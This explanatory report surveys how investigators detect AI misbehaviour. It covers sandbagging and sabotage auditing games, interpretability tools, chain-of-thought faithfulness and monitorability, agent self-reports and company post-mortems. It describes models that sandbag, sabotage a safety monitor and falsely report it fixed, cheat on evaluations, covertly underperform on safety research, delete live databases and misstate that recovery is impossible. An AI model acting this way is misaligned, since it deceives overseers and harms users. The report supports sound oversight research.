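In the first phase, the team concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to release. Cedar copied a weaker model so closely that its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Yew was a copy of the small model the team had been given as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, so it found Yew's ordinary failures suspicious. An AI tool that read the transcripts had the same problem, treating Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as a possible sign of deliberate calibration because it was so close to half.

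The internal evidence was better than the team realised. It came from probes, simple detectors trained to tell two kinds of internal activity apart, in this case the activity behind honest and dishonest statements. The probes gave clearly raised readings on Cedar across many tests, but they also fired on double negatives and didn't work at all on Oak. The team had no good way to tell which readings to believe, so it mostly ignored them.

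The team used its training access to train every model except Yew, which it ran out of time for, on one correct worked answer. It then looked for a jump in the model's score, reasoning that a model with a hidden ability should need very little help to show it. This exposed Cedar, but some honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on the science test, so the team continued to suspect it. The team also had no time to train Oak on a hacking exercise. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking, and dropped an accusation that had been correct. When the researchers later did the training the team had skipped, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

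Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer recovered the full ability of both sandbaggers on the task concerned. That may be all a tester needs, but it doesn't show whether the model was hiding anything, which an investigator would want to know.

The difficulty came largely from the red team's effort. In a practice game with simpler models, where the red team made little effort, the blue team had 40 hours. It identified one of the two sandbagging models, had some suspicion of the other and made no false accusations. After the main game, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders and found that features connected with errors and hedging were more active in the sandbagging models. But in the original, honest Llama model, the most active feature during tests was for refusing unethical requests, though none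 of the tests involved a refusal. A blue team could easily have mistaken that for evidence of sandbagging.

### A person and an agent together

The investigators did much better in a game at Anthropic, mainly because the models weren't hiding. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and left two benign. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem as solved. An auditing agent generated roughly 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who audits Anthropic's models before their real releases, had two hours to judge the five models and classified all of them correctly.

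The agent's summary and average scores would have exposed only one saboteur. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other erratic behaviour. In this game, Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts that the agent had scored highest.

The benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, which made the task harder. It was easy in other ways, because the sabotaging models had not been trained in concealment and also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic.

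### Whether a good tool makes a better investigator

A tool may reveal the right clue without helping its user identify the fault. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AuditBench* with 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and faked solutions to programming problems. They planted the behaviours in half the models using conversations that demonstrate them, and in the other half using invented documents that describe them. They then trained every model not to confess, by a weaker or a stronger method.

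The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It ended each attempt by submitting ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right. This scoring is generous, because an investigator in a real case would still have to work out which of the ten explanations was correct.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
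| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| The user's next message for the model to write, with a helper | 53.2% |
| The opening words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated tester called Petri | 30.9% |
| A push towards honesty in the model's internal activity | 22.3% |

The helper is another AI model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and hands over the results. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat (34.5% to 35.0%). The techniques were useful, but the agent didn't use them well on its own. It never tried raw text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

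Some tools hurt the agent's performance by distracting it. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to pursue suspicions from the summaries.

In other runs the agent had the clue but couldn't interpret it. For the model that faked its programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for faked results. Thinking of the right idea to test is probably the hardest part of an investigation to build a tool for, because it is much harder than checking the idea.

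Tools for reading internal activity helped mainly on the easiest models, those with planted documents and the weaker concealment training, where they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they made the agent slightly worse. Sheshadri and colleagues do report successes, including on a model that disparaged AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 or 15 of 16 with other tools.

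The results also depend on the investigator. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger agent might use the same tools better. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that automated auditors' findings about the same model can change with the resources they are given, such as a codebase. A success rate therefore reflects the tool, the investigator and the briefing together.

It is less clear how much of this applies to people. Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways that people wouldn't, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a person. The best-known controlled studies with people are from before 2025 and used far simpler models. In the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had 3,800 participants predict apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who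 could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a situation closer to the investigator's in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on a planted irrelevant clue, such as a blurred background, and tested three kinds of explanation. The explanations mostly failed when the user didn't already know which clue to look for. Some also pointed to a dependence that didn't exist, much as the probes did with double negatives. These studies are mainly of historical interest for language models, but like the more recent results, they suggest that an explanation is most useful to someone who already suspects the right fault.

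### Whether planted faults are a fair test

Planted faults arise differently from real ones. They usually come from brief extra training on a narrow set of texts. This training can leave traces of its subject throughout the model's internal activity, even when the model is processing unrelated input. A tool that detects those traces could succeed in these experiments but miss a fault that arose by accident.

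Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this worry on small models with harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained in each quirk by seven methods, adjusting the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often in each version. The same tool could detect a quirk easily in one version and barely at all in another. The most realistic version, in which they mixed the quirk into the data for the model's ordinary later training instead of training it in afterwards, was often among the hardest to detect. Sparse autoencoders revealed so little that the researchers left them out of the main results.

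The pattern also changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model, so nobody can estimate the success rate on real faults by reducing the rate from a game by a fixed amount. *AuditBench* used several training methods partly for this reason, and its average success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which type most resembles a model with a real fault.

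Planting a fault can also make tools look worse than they are. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined models that other researchers had trained to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car. The training had damaged some of them so badly that they gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens, the tool in the *PatchLens* workshop, improved at revealing the hidden rule. They recommend checking that a model with a planted fault still converses and reasons like the original before using it to judge a tool.

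The sandbagging game may have been unrealistically hard for a similar reason. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason in writing about doing so. A model that had to decide for itself when to underperform might show that reasoning in its transcript.

The most direct reply to the objection is to study faults that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour that had arisen on its own, mostly in response to real users' prompts. An agent picked out something unexpected, proposed causes, edited the prompt and collected 30 responses to each version. In one case Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a small random-number function, whose two parameters were called "max" and "min", in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake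 appeared in 1 of 30. An investigation like this costs a dollar or two.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the known effects of the edits to test the tools. They showed another agent a transcript and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. All three tools had helped in games with planted faults, but none helped here. The result was the same when models from three different companies made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. Three of the researchers had also worked on the natural language autoencoder, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

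Their explanation is that a planted fault shows up as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, while the cause of a natural fault is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools showed both the relevant idea and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder stated the cause outright for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also reports no clear gains for agents from current tools, but it relies on work by the same group, so it isn't independent evidence.

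The experiment covers only which part of a prompt set off a behaviour, not where in training the tendency came from. In the Marks game, by contrast, agents used the natural language autoencoder to find a root cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe a case where the tool led to the root cause of a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

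Karvonen and colleagues are not persuaded by such cases. They found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in this case and three others that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published, from a description of the behaviour alone. This suggests that investigators could have had the same idea without the tool, though during a real audit they might not have thought of it, or might have had many others to check first.

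When investigators can reproduce a behaviour, editing the prompt and running the model again takes little effort and doesn't depend on reading the model's internals correctly. Reading internal activity matters most for questions that re-running the model can't answer, such as whether it suspected it was being tested but never wrote that down. For those questions, nobody has a known answer to check the readings against.

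## How far a system's own account can be trusted

Investigators who want to know what a model suspected or intended often begin with its self-reports, meaning anything it writes about its own reasons or actions. Some appear in the chain of thought during the run, and others are answers to questions asked afterwards. OpenAI has also experimented with training models to end a task with a "confession", a report of what they did wrong. The model generates all of these the same way it generates its other text, so none of them is a recording of the computation behind an action.

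In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database that held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When its user, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, asked what had happened, the agent admitted running the command and wrote that it had "panicked" when the database seemed to be empty. It also told him, falsely, that the data could not be rolled back to an earlier version. Lemkin believed this until he tried the rollback himself and it worked.

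The agent's admission was true, and anyone with the logs could have confirmed it. Its statement about the rollback was false and did the most harm, since a user who believes that the data is gone may stop trying to recover it. Without a published investigation, it isn't clear whether the agent had any grounds for this claim. It may have written a plausible answer without checking. The remark about panicking is neither clearly true nor clearly false, and it gives an engineer nothing to fix.

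### Whether written reasoning mentions what mattered

In April 2025 Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions something that is known to have changed its answer. They gave a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it or hidden data that seemed to contain the answer key. If the model switched to the hinted option when the hint was present, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

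The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. Instead, they often wrote a false argument for the wrong option. This is worse for an investigator than no explanation, because the transcript contains a false reason for the action.

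Other researchers have questioned whether failing to mention a hint means that the reasoning is false. Exame also describes a July 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. For some models, other measures counted more than half of the explanations that failed to mention the hint as faithful. Similarly, a person who has glanced at the answer key might work through a genuine derivation more confidently without mentioning the glance.

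The hints were also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a test without them, using pairs of opposite questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini was inconsistent in this way in 13% of cases, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

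The same Claude model looks unreliable on the hint test and almost perfect on this one because the two tests measure different things. The hint test measures how often the model mentions an outside influence when that influence has already changed its answer. The paired questions detect a bias only if it is strong enough to make the model contradict itself. Investigations are usually closer to the hint test, because investigators already know that something went wrong and want to know whether the cause appears in the transcript.

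### The case for reading it anyway

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by researchers from several competing AI companies and from outside them, argues for monitoring models' written reasoning. A model can only work out so much internally, so on a hard enough task it has to write down intermediate results and use the text as working memory. People who read the text can then see part of the work. The paper accepts that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that changes in how companies train models could remove this advantage.

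METR tested a version of this argument in August 2025 by making the hints harder to use. When a model had to work something out before it could use a hint, its chain of thought almost always showed that it had used the hint. The low figures in Anthropic's test may therefore apply mostly to influences that take no effort to follow, such as a professor's opinion, and less to behaviour that takes a lot of effort, such as planning a break-in over dozens of steps.

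The reasoning also doesn't have to be completely faithful to be useful. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues measured how well a second model could detect particular properties of a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. Monitors that read the reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only the actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. *Lie to Me* (2026) argues, conversely, that reasoning can look faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out an important factor.

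Seeing a model's reasoning doesn't always help a reviewer catch its violations. In a simulated security exercise that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked transcripts in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't said how many transcripts were involved or why the monitor did worse with the reasoning, which may have made the violations sound justified. The two models are closely related and may miss the same things, so a person or an unrelated model might have done better. Until the cause is known, investigators would probably be wise to review the actions and note what looks wrong before reading the model's reasoning.

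### Less visible reasoning in 2026

The argument from working memory depends on how much a model can do without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with mathematics problems, rated by how long they would take a student who is good at competitions. According to Ifeng's report (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes with no written working, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. A model with this ability could make fairly complicated decisions that leave no trace in its transcript.

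Models have also become better at controlling their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about their own reasoning. It treated this as good news, since a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026) gives later figures for reasoning of roughly 750 to 1,250 tokens (the pieces of text that models produce). GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.

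OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after their basic training can also do more without written reasoning, and that some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Training on scored tasks or on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling its reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities, working without written reasoning and controlling it, imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more capable. Companies want better text prediction, so they are unlikely to give it up to keep reasoning visible.

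AISI reached a similar conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the useful properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

These results show what models can do when asked, which may differ from what they do in ordinary use. AISI gave models explicit instructions in its tests of control over reasoning, and Ifeng notes that AISI did not report how often such behaviour occurs in practice. Models also still had difficulty maintaining this control across tens of thousands of words. OpenAI says it has seen no sign of Astra concealing reasoning inside unrelated text, and that the model breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

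A change in how often a model writes down its beliefs matters most when an investigator searches a transcript for a belief and doesn't find it. Suppose it seems equally likely that an agent did or didn't mistake a live system for a test. If the model would have written down that belief nine times in ten, a transcript that never mentions it cuts the probability from 50% to about 9%. If the model would have written it down only three times in ten, the probability falls only to about 41%. In both cases, a clear statement of the belief is good evidence, as long as the model doesn't write such statements at random.

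Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that made written reasoning more informative, both in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately damaged and in undamaged ones. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular one, as can happen when training penalises what models write.

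### Asking the model afterwards

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the steps it used. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two routes at once. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit exactly, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to make 15 and carrying the 1 to the tens.

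Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding numbers. There is no reason to think that the model was hiding anything. Its explanation accurately describes how people add, but not how the model did. An agent's explanation of why it deleted a folder could go wrong in the same way, by describing why a person might have done it, and would be much harder to check.

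Models may still have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released in 2025, Lindsey (2026) points out that conversation alone can't separate real introspection from invention. Lindsey therefore recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* (2025), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed in about 20% of trials, and less advanced models did much worse. The better models rarely claimed to notice a thought when there was none.

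In another experiment, closer to questioning a model after an incident, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had meant to write the word, and would make up a reason. A model's answer about whether it meant to do something therefore seems to depend partly on real information about its earlier state, but its explanation of why can still be invented.

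So it matters which copy of the model investigators question. If they add a question to the end of the original conversation, the model processes its earlier text again and has roughly the same internal activity to draw on. A fresh copy that reads a summary of the incident doesn't have this advantage, and neither does a newer release. Some products also drop old reasoning from the conversation, so the model can't read what it wrote at the time. Anthropic's questioning of Claude Opus 4.6 during its inquiry into the 2026 incidents depends on the same conditions.

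Direct questions about misconduct produce unreliable answers too. AISI ran each of five leading models 475 times on hacking exercises, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Some had written almost no reasoning for the step where they cheated. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but a denial from one of them would still be nearly worthless as evidence.

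Follow-up questions can be useful if the investigator reads more than the answer. Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better when they could also see the reasoning a model wrote before answering a follow-up question. Users of finished products often can't see this reasoning.

### Training models to confess

In its confessions experiment of December 2025, OpenAI tried to get models to report misconduct without being pressed. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a confession, which lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a violation doesn't lower the main answer's score, so training doesn't reward hiding one.

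In one test, a model had to write code that ran faster than was physically possible. It reset the timer so that its code appeared to take no time, and admitted this in its confession. Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Read literally, this is a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess. If a model broke the rules in a fifth of its responses, a 4.4% rate would mean it failed to confess roughly one violation in five.

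The method works only if the scoring model can recognise a dishonest confession. OpenAI argues that this is easier than it sounds, because telling the truth takes less effort than inventing a consistent lie. To test the idea, the researchers trained a model with a poor scorer for its main answers. The model learned to exploit the scorer but still confessed to doing so. This is encouraging, because investigators most need a confession when ordinary training has gone wrong.

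Most of the missed confessions seem to have come from confusion, where the model broke an instruction without realising it. More honesty training wouldn't help much with these cases, because an agent that has misunderstood its instructions could honestly report no violations. The Replit agent's claim about the rollback may also have come from confusion.

Training can also make self-reports worse, as it did when researchers trained the *AuditBench* models not to confess. When pushed towards honesty, those models confessed to things they hadn't done, so investigators need to know how often a model confesses falsely before they rely on its confessions.

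### From an account to evidence

A self-report contains many separate statements, and checking each one makes more sense than deciding whether to trust the whole report. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Jer Crane, the company's founder, asked the agent about the deletion and published its reply, which Raj (2026) quotes in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*. The agent had run into a problem with login details while working on a staging system, a copy used for testing.

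| Statement in the agent's reply | How an investigator could check it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | Read the instructions in the transcript |
| It hadn't read the hosting company's documentation | Look for any step that opened the documentation |
| It had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging system | Look for the guess in reasoning written before the command |
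| It deleted the data to fix the login problem | Remove the login problem, run the task again many times, and count deletions |

The first two statements take minutes to check. The third is about a belief, and text from before the deletion is much better evidence of it than text from afterwards, when the agent had already seen the result. The fourth is about a reason, and re-running can show whether the login problem set off the deletion, but not whether "fixing" it is a good description of what happened inside the model.

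The reply also put all the blame on the agent. Crane reported facts that are easier to act on. The agent had found an access token in an unrelated file, the token had been created only for managing web addresses but could also delete data, and the hosting company didn't ask for confirmation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026) quotes Crane as saying that the story isn't about one bad agent. A dramatic confession can draw attention away from faults like these, and a model may produce one mainly because the question sounds like an accusation. Investigators can check for this by asking the question many times, in neutral and accusing versions, and keeping only the details that don't depend on the wording.

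Self-reports help investigators find leads and put events in order. An agent can save them hours of reading by pointing to the file that contained a token or the step at which its plan changed. Investigators still need to check its account against the logs, especially since some agents in the attack on Hugging Face falsified entries in their own transcripts.

Written reasoning is probably most useful as evidence of what the model believed at the time. In AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra, Financial Express reports, the model often acknowledged the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them. That makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely in those runs. However, a belief the model wrote down may not have affected what it did. Exame reports that in one OpenAI test, six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In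 real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes studied. Because models write this so often, finding it in a transcript from an incident doesn't show that it caused the incident.

Motive is the hardest thing to establish from a self-report. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed that the model did poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. Most of the transcripts contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. The researchers exposed it by giving Astra matched coding tasks with different descriptions. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was presented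 as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI thinks Astra may have found the tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse openly. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits this explanation. The researchers have no evidence of a deliberate strategy, but they haven't ruled one out. Asking Astra wouldn't settle this, because a model sabotaging the research and a model uneasy about it could both give the innocent explanation.

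Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the next models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI now tests for this directly, as it explains in *How we measure alignment* (2026). Such a test can show how often, and under what conditions, a model misreports its work, even if nobody can say why. For a user deciding whether to rely on the next report, knowing how often this happens is probably more useful than knowing why.

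## Company post-mortems of odd behaviour in released products

When a widely used AI product starts behaving strangely, the company that makes it can check logs, compare older versions, examine the training data and talk to the staff who made the latest changes. It may later publish a post-mortem, a written account of what happened, why, and what will change. In the post-mortems below, engineers worked from that evidence rather than from anything the model wrote about itself.

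Models can produce text in the wrong language for very different reasons, and a search of the training data won't reveal all of them. An early Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian because of faulty training examples. In August 2025, Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which Anthropic traced to a misconfigured server (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). OpenAI's coding agent Codex sometimes switched to Korean in the middle of an answer, and its developers traced this to a bug in software that holds the model's output to a fixed format (*Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo, 2025).

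### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users complained almost at once that the model praised everything. When one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it "has potential". The model also validated people's doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, which worried OpenAI more. Staff watched the feedback over the weekend and changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation) late on Sunday. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

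In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI attributed the model's flattery to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Three days later it gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. Each scores a different quality of an answer, such as correctness or safety, and the weights given to them shape how the model behaves. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

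OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither post describes retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery went away.

The tests before release missed the problem for two reasons. None of the offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of everyone else. The group liked the new version, but a test of whether users are pleased will count a model's trying too hard to please them as an improvement. The thumbs-up signal had the same weakness, so the A/B test couldn't serve as a check on it.

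Some of the experts who do OpenAI's "vibe checks" had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. This is tacit knowledge, like that which developers use to guess where a bug is, and it is similarly hard to prove to anyone else. The numbers were good, and OpenAI released the update despite the experts' unexplained feeling. It later called this the wrong decision. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) considered it the biggest mistake of the affair.

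The testers may have been more specific than OpenAI's post suggests. The company wrote that hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, the usual term for this kind of flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

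Both accounts could be true if the discussion never made it into the formal test results, but they call for different fixes. OpenAI mostly needed a test for the problem if the testers couldn't name it, and needed to give the testers more say over releases if they had named it. It promised to do both, and said it would block a launch on qualitative evidence even when the numbers look good.

### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

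Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic at first couldn't tell these reports from the usual complaints, and opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. The model hadn't changed, but engineers eventually found three bugs in the systems that run it.

The earliest bug, from August 5, at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. If misrouting cut the chance of a right answer from 80% to 60%, the average across all requests would fall by only 0.16 percentage points, which no ordinary benchmark would detect. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers increased the misrouting, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Complaints jumped that day, but nobody immediately connected them with the change.

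The system also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports conflicted. Two more bugs had gone live on August 25 and 26. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip, and the bugs caused different symptoms and affected different models and platforms, so the combined reports looked like a random decline in quality.

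Anthropic's evaluations didn't help much, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also made the investigation harder, because they limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially unreported ones. Engineers could know that answers had got worse without being able to look at a bad one. Most users would probably want to keep those rules, and Anthropic plans to build better tools for working from the reports that users choose to send.

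The last bug was the hardest to isolate. In December 2024, engineers noticed that on Google's chips the most probable token was sometimes missing from the list Claude chooses from, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to two parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision and so could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025, they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround.

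The workaround had also been hiding a second fault. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and on some settings this method returned completely wrong ones. Whether it failed depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers eventually reproduced the fault in a short piece of code that gave wrong results on Google's chips and correct ones on ordinary processors, so the fault lay in how the method ran on Google's chips. They sent the code to the method's developers and switched to an exact method.

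Anthropic could not reproduce this bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too, as a precaution. By then it was mid-September, about six weeks after the first complaints.

### Grok's extremist posts

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who tag it on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated a neo-Nazi trope over 100 times in an hour. xAI published its explanation on July 12, four days after taking Grok's replies offline. The website *Groks instructies* reproduces the statement in full.

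According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 accidentally added a set of outdated instructions to what Grok received with each post. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. To find out which instructions were responsible, they ran ablations, removing parts of the input and checking whether the behaviour changed. They singled out three lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In xAI's view, these lines led Grok to match whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

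This was one of the fastest and most specific explanations any company has given for such an incident, but it may well be incomplete. xAI stressed that the update was independent of the underlying language model. An ablation can show that certain lines set off the behaviour in this model, but not that the model was sound. A different model given the same three lines might have been only rude. xAI could have tested this by giving the lines to other models, as the firm with the deleted archive did with an older release, but it mentioned no such test in its statement.

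Musk seemed to doubt that instructions alone had caused the behaviour. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes his July 12 post about spending hours on the system prompt, in which he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Before xAI's statement came out, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget for *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a likelier cause than a prompt, but that it was hard to be sure without knowing the training data. The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's explanation "easily falsified", according to *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist, antisemitic posts*, a news report reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

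Outsiders' one piece of evidence, Grok's published system prompt, probably misled them. xAI had started publishing the prompts after an earlier scandal in May, and people noticed that a recent version included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", a change that PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X* also describes. Many suspected this line, and xAI deleted it. But xAI later blamed different lines, which its software had added separately, so the published prompt apparently didn't include everything the model received.

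xAI didn't publish the results of its ablations, and it left open whether tests before release had given any warning. Members of Congress from both parties asked about this in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). They also asked what had become of the safeguards xAI promised in May, which, as CNBC Africa reported, included reviews of prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok around the clock. In July the faulty instructions were still live for 16 hours.

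### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much less harmful fault and a more thorough search for its cause. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in the model's answers asked colleagues to check for those words too. "Goblin" was 175% more common in ChatGPT than before the launch. Nobody was alarmed, and the problem came back a few months later.

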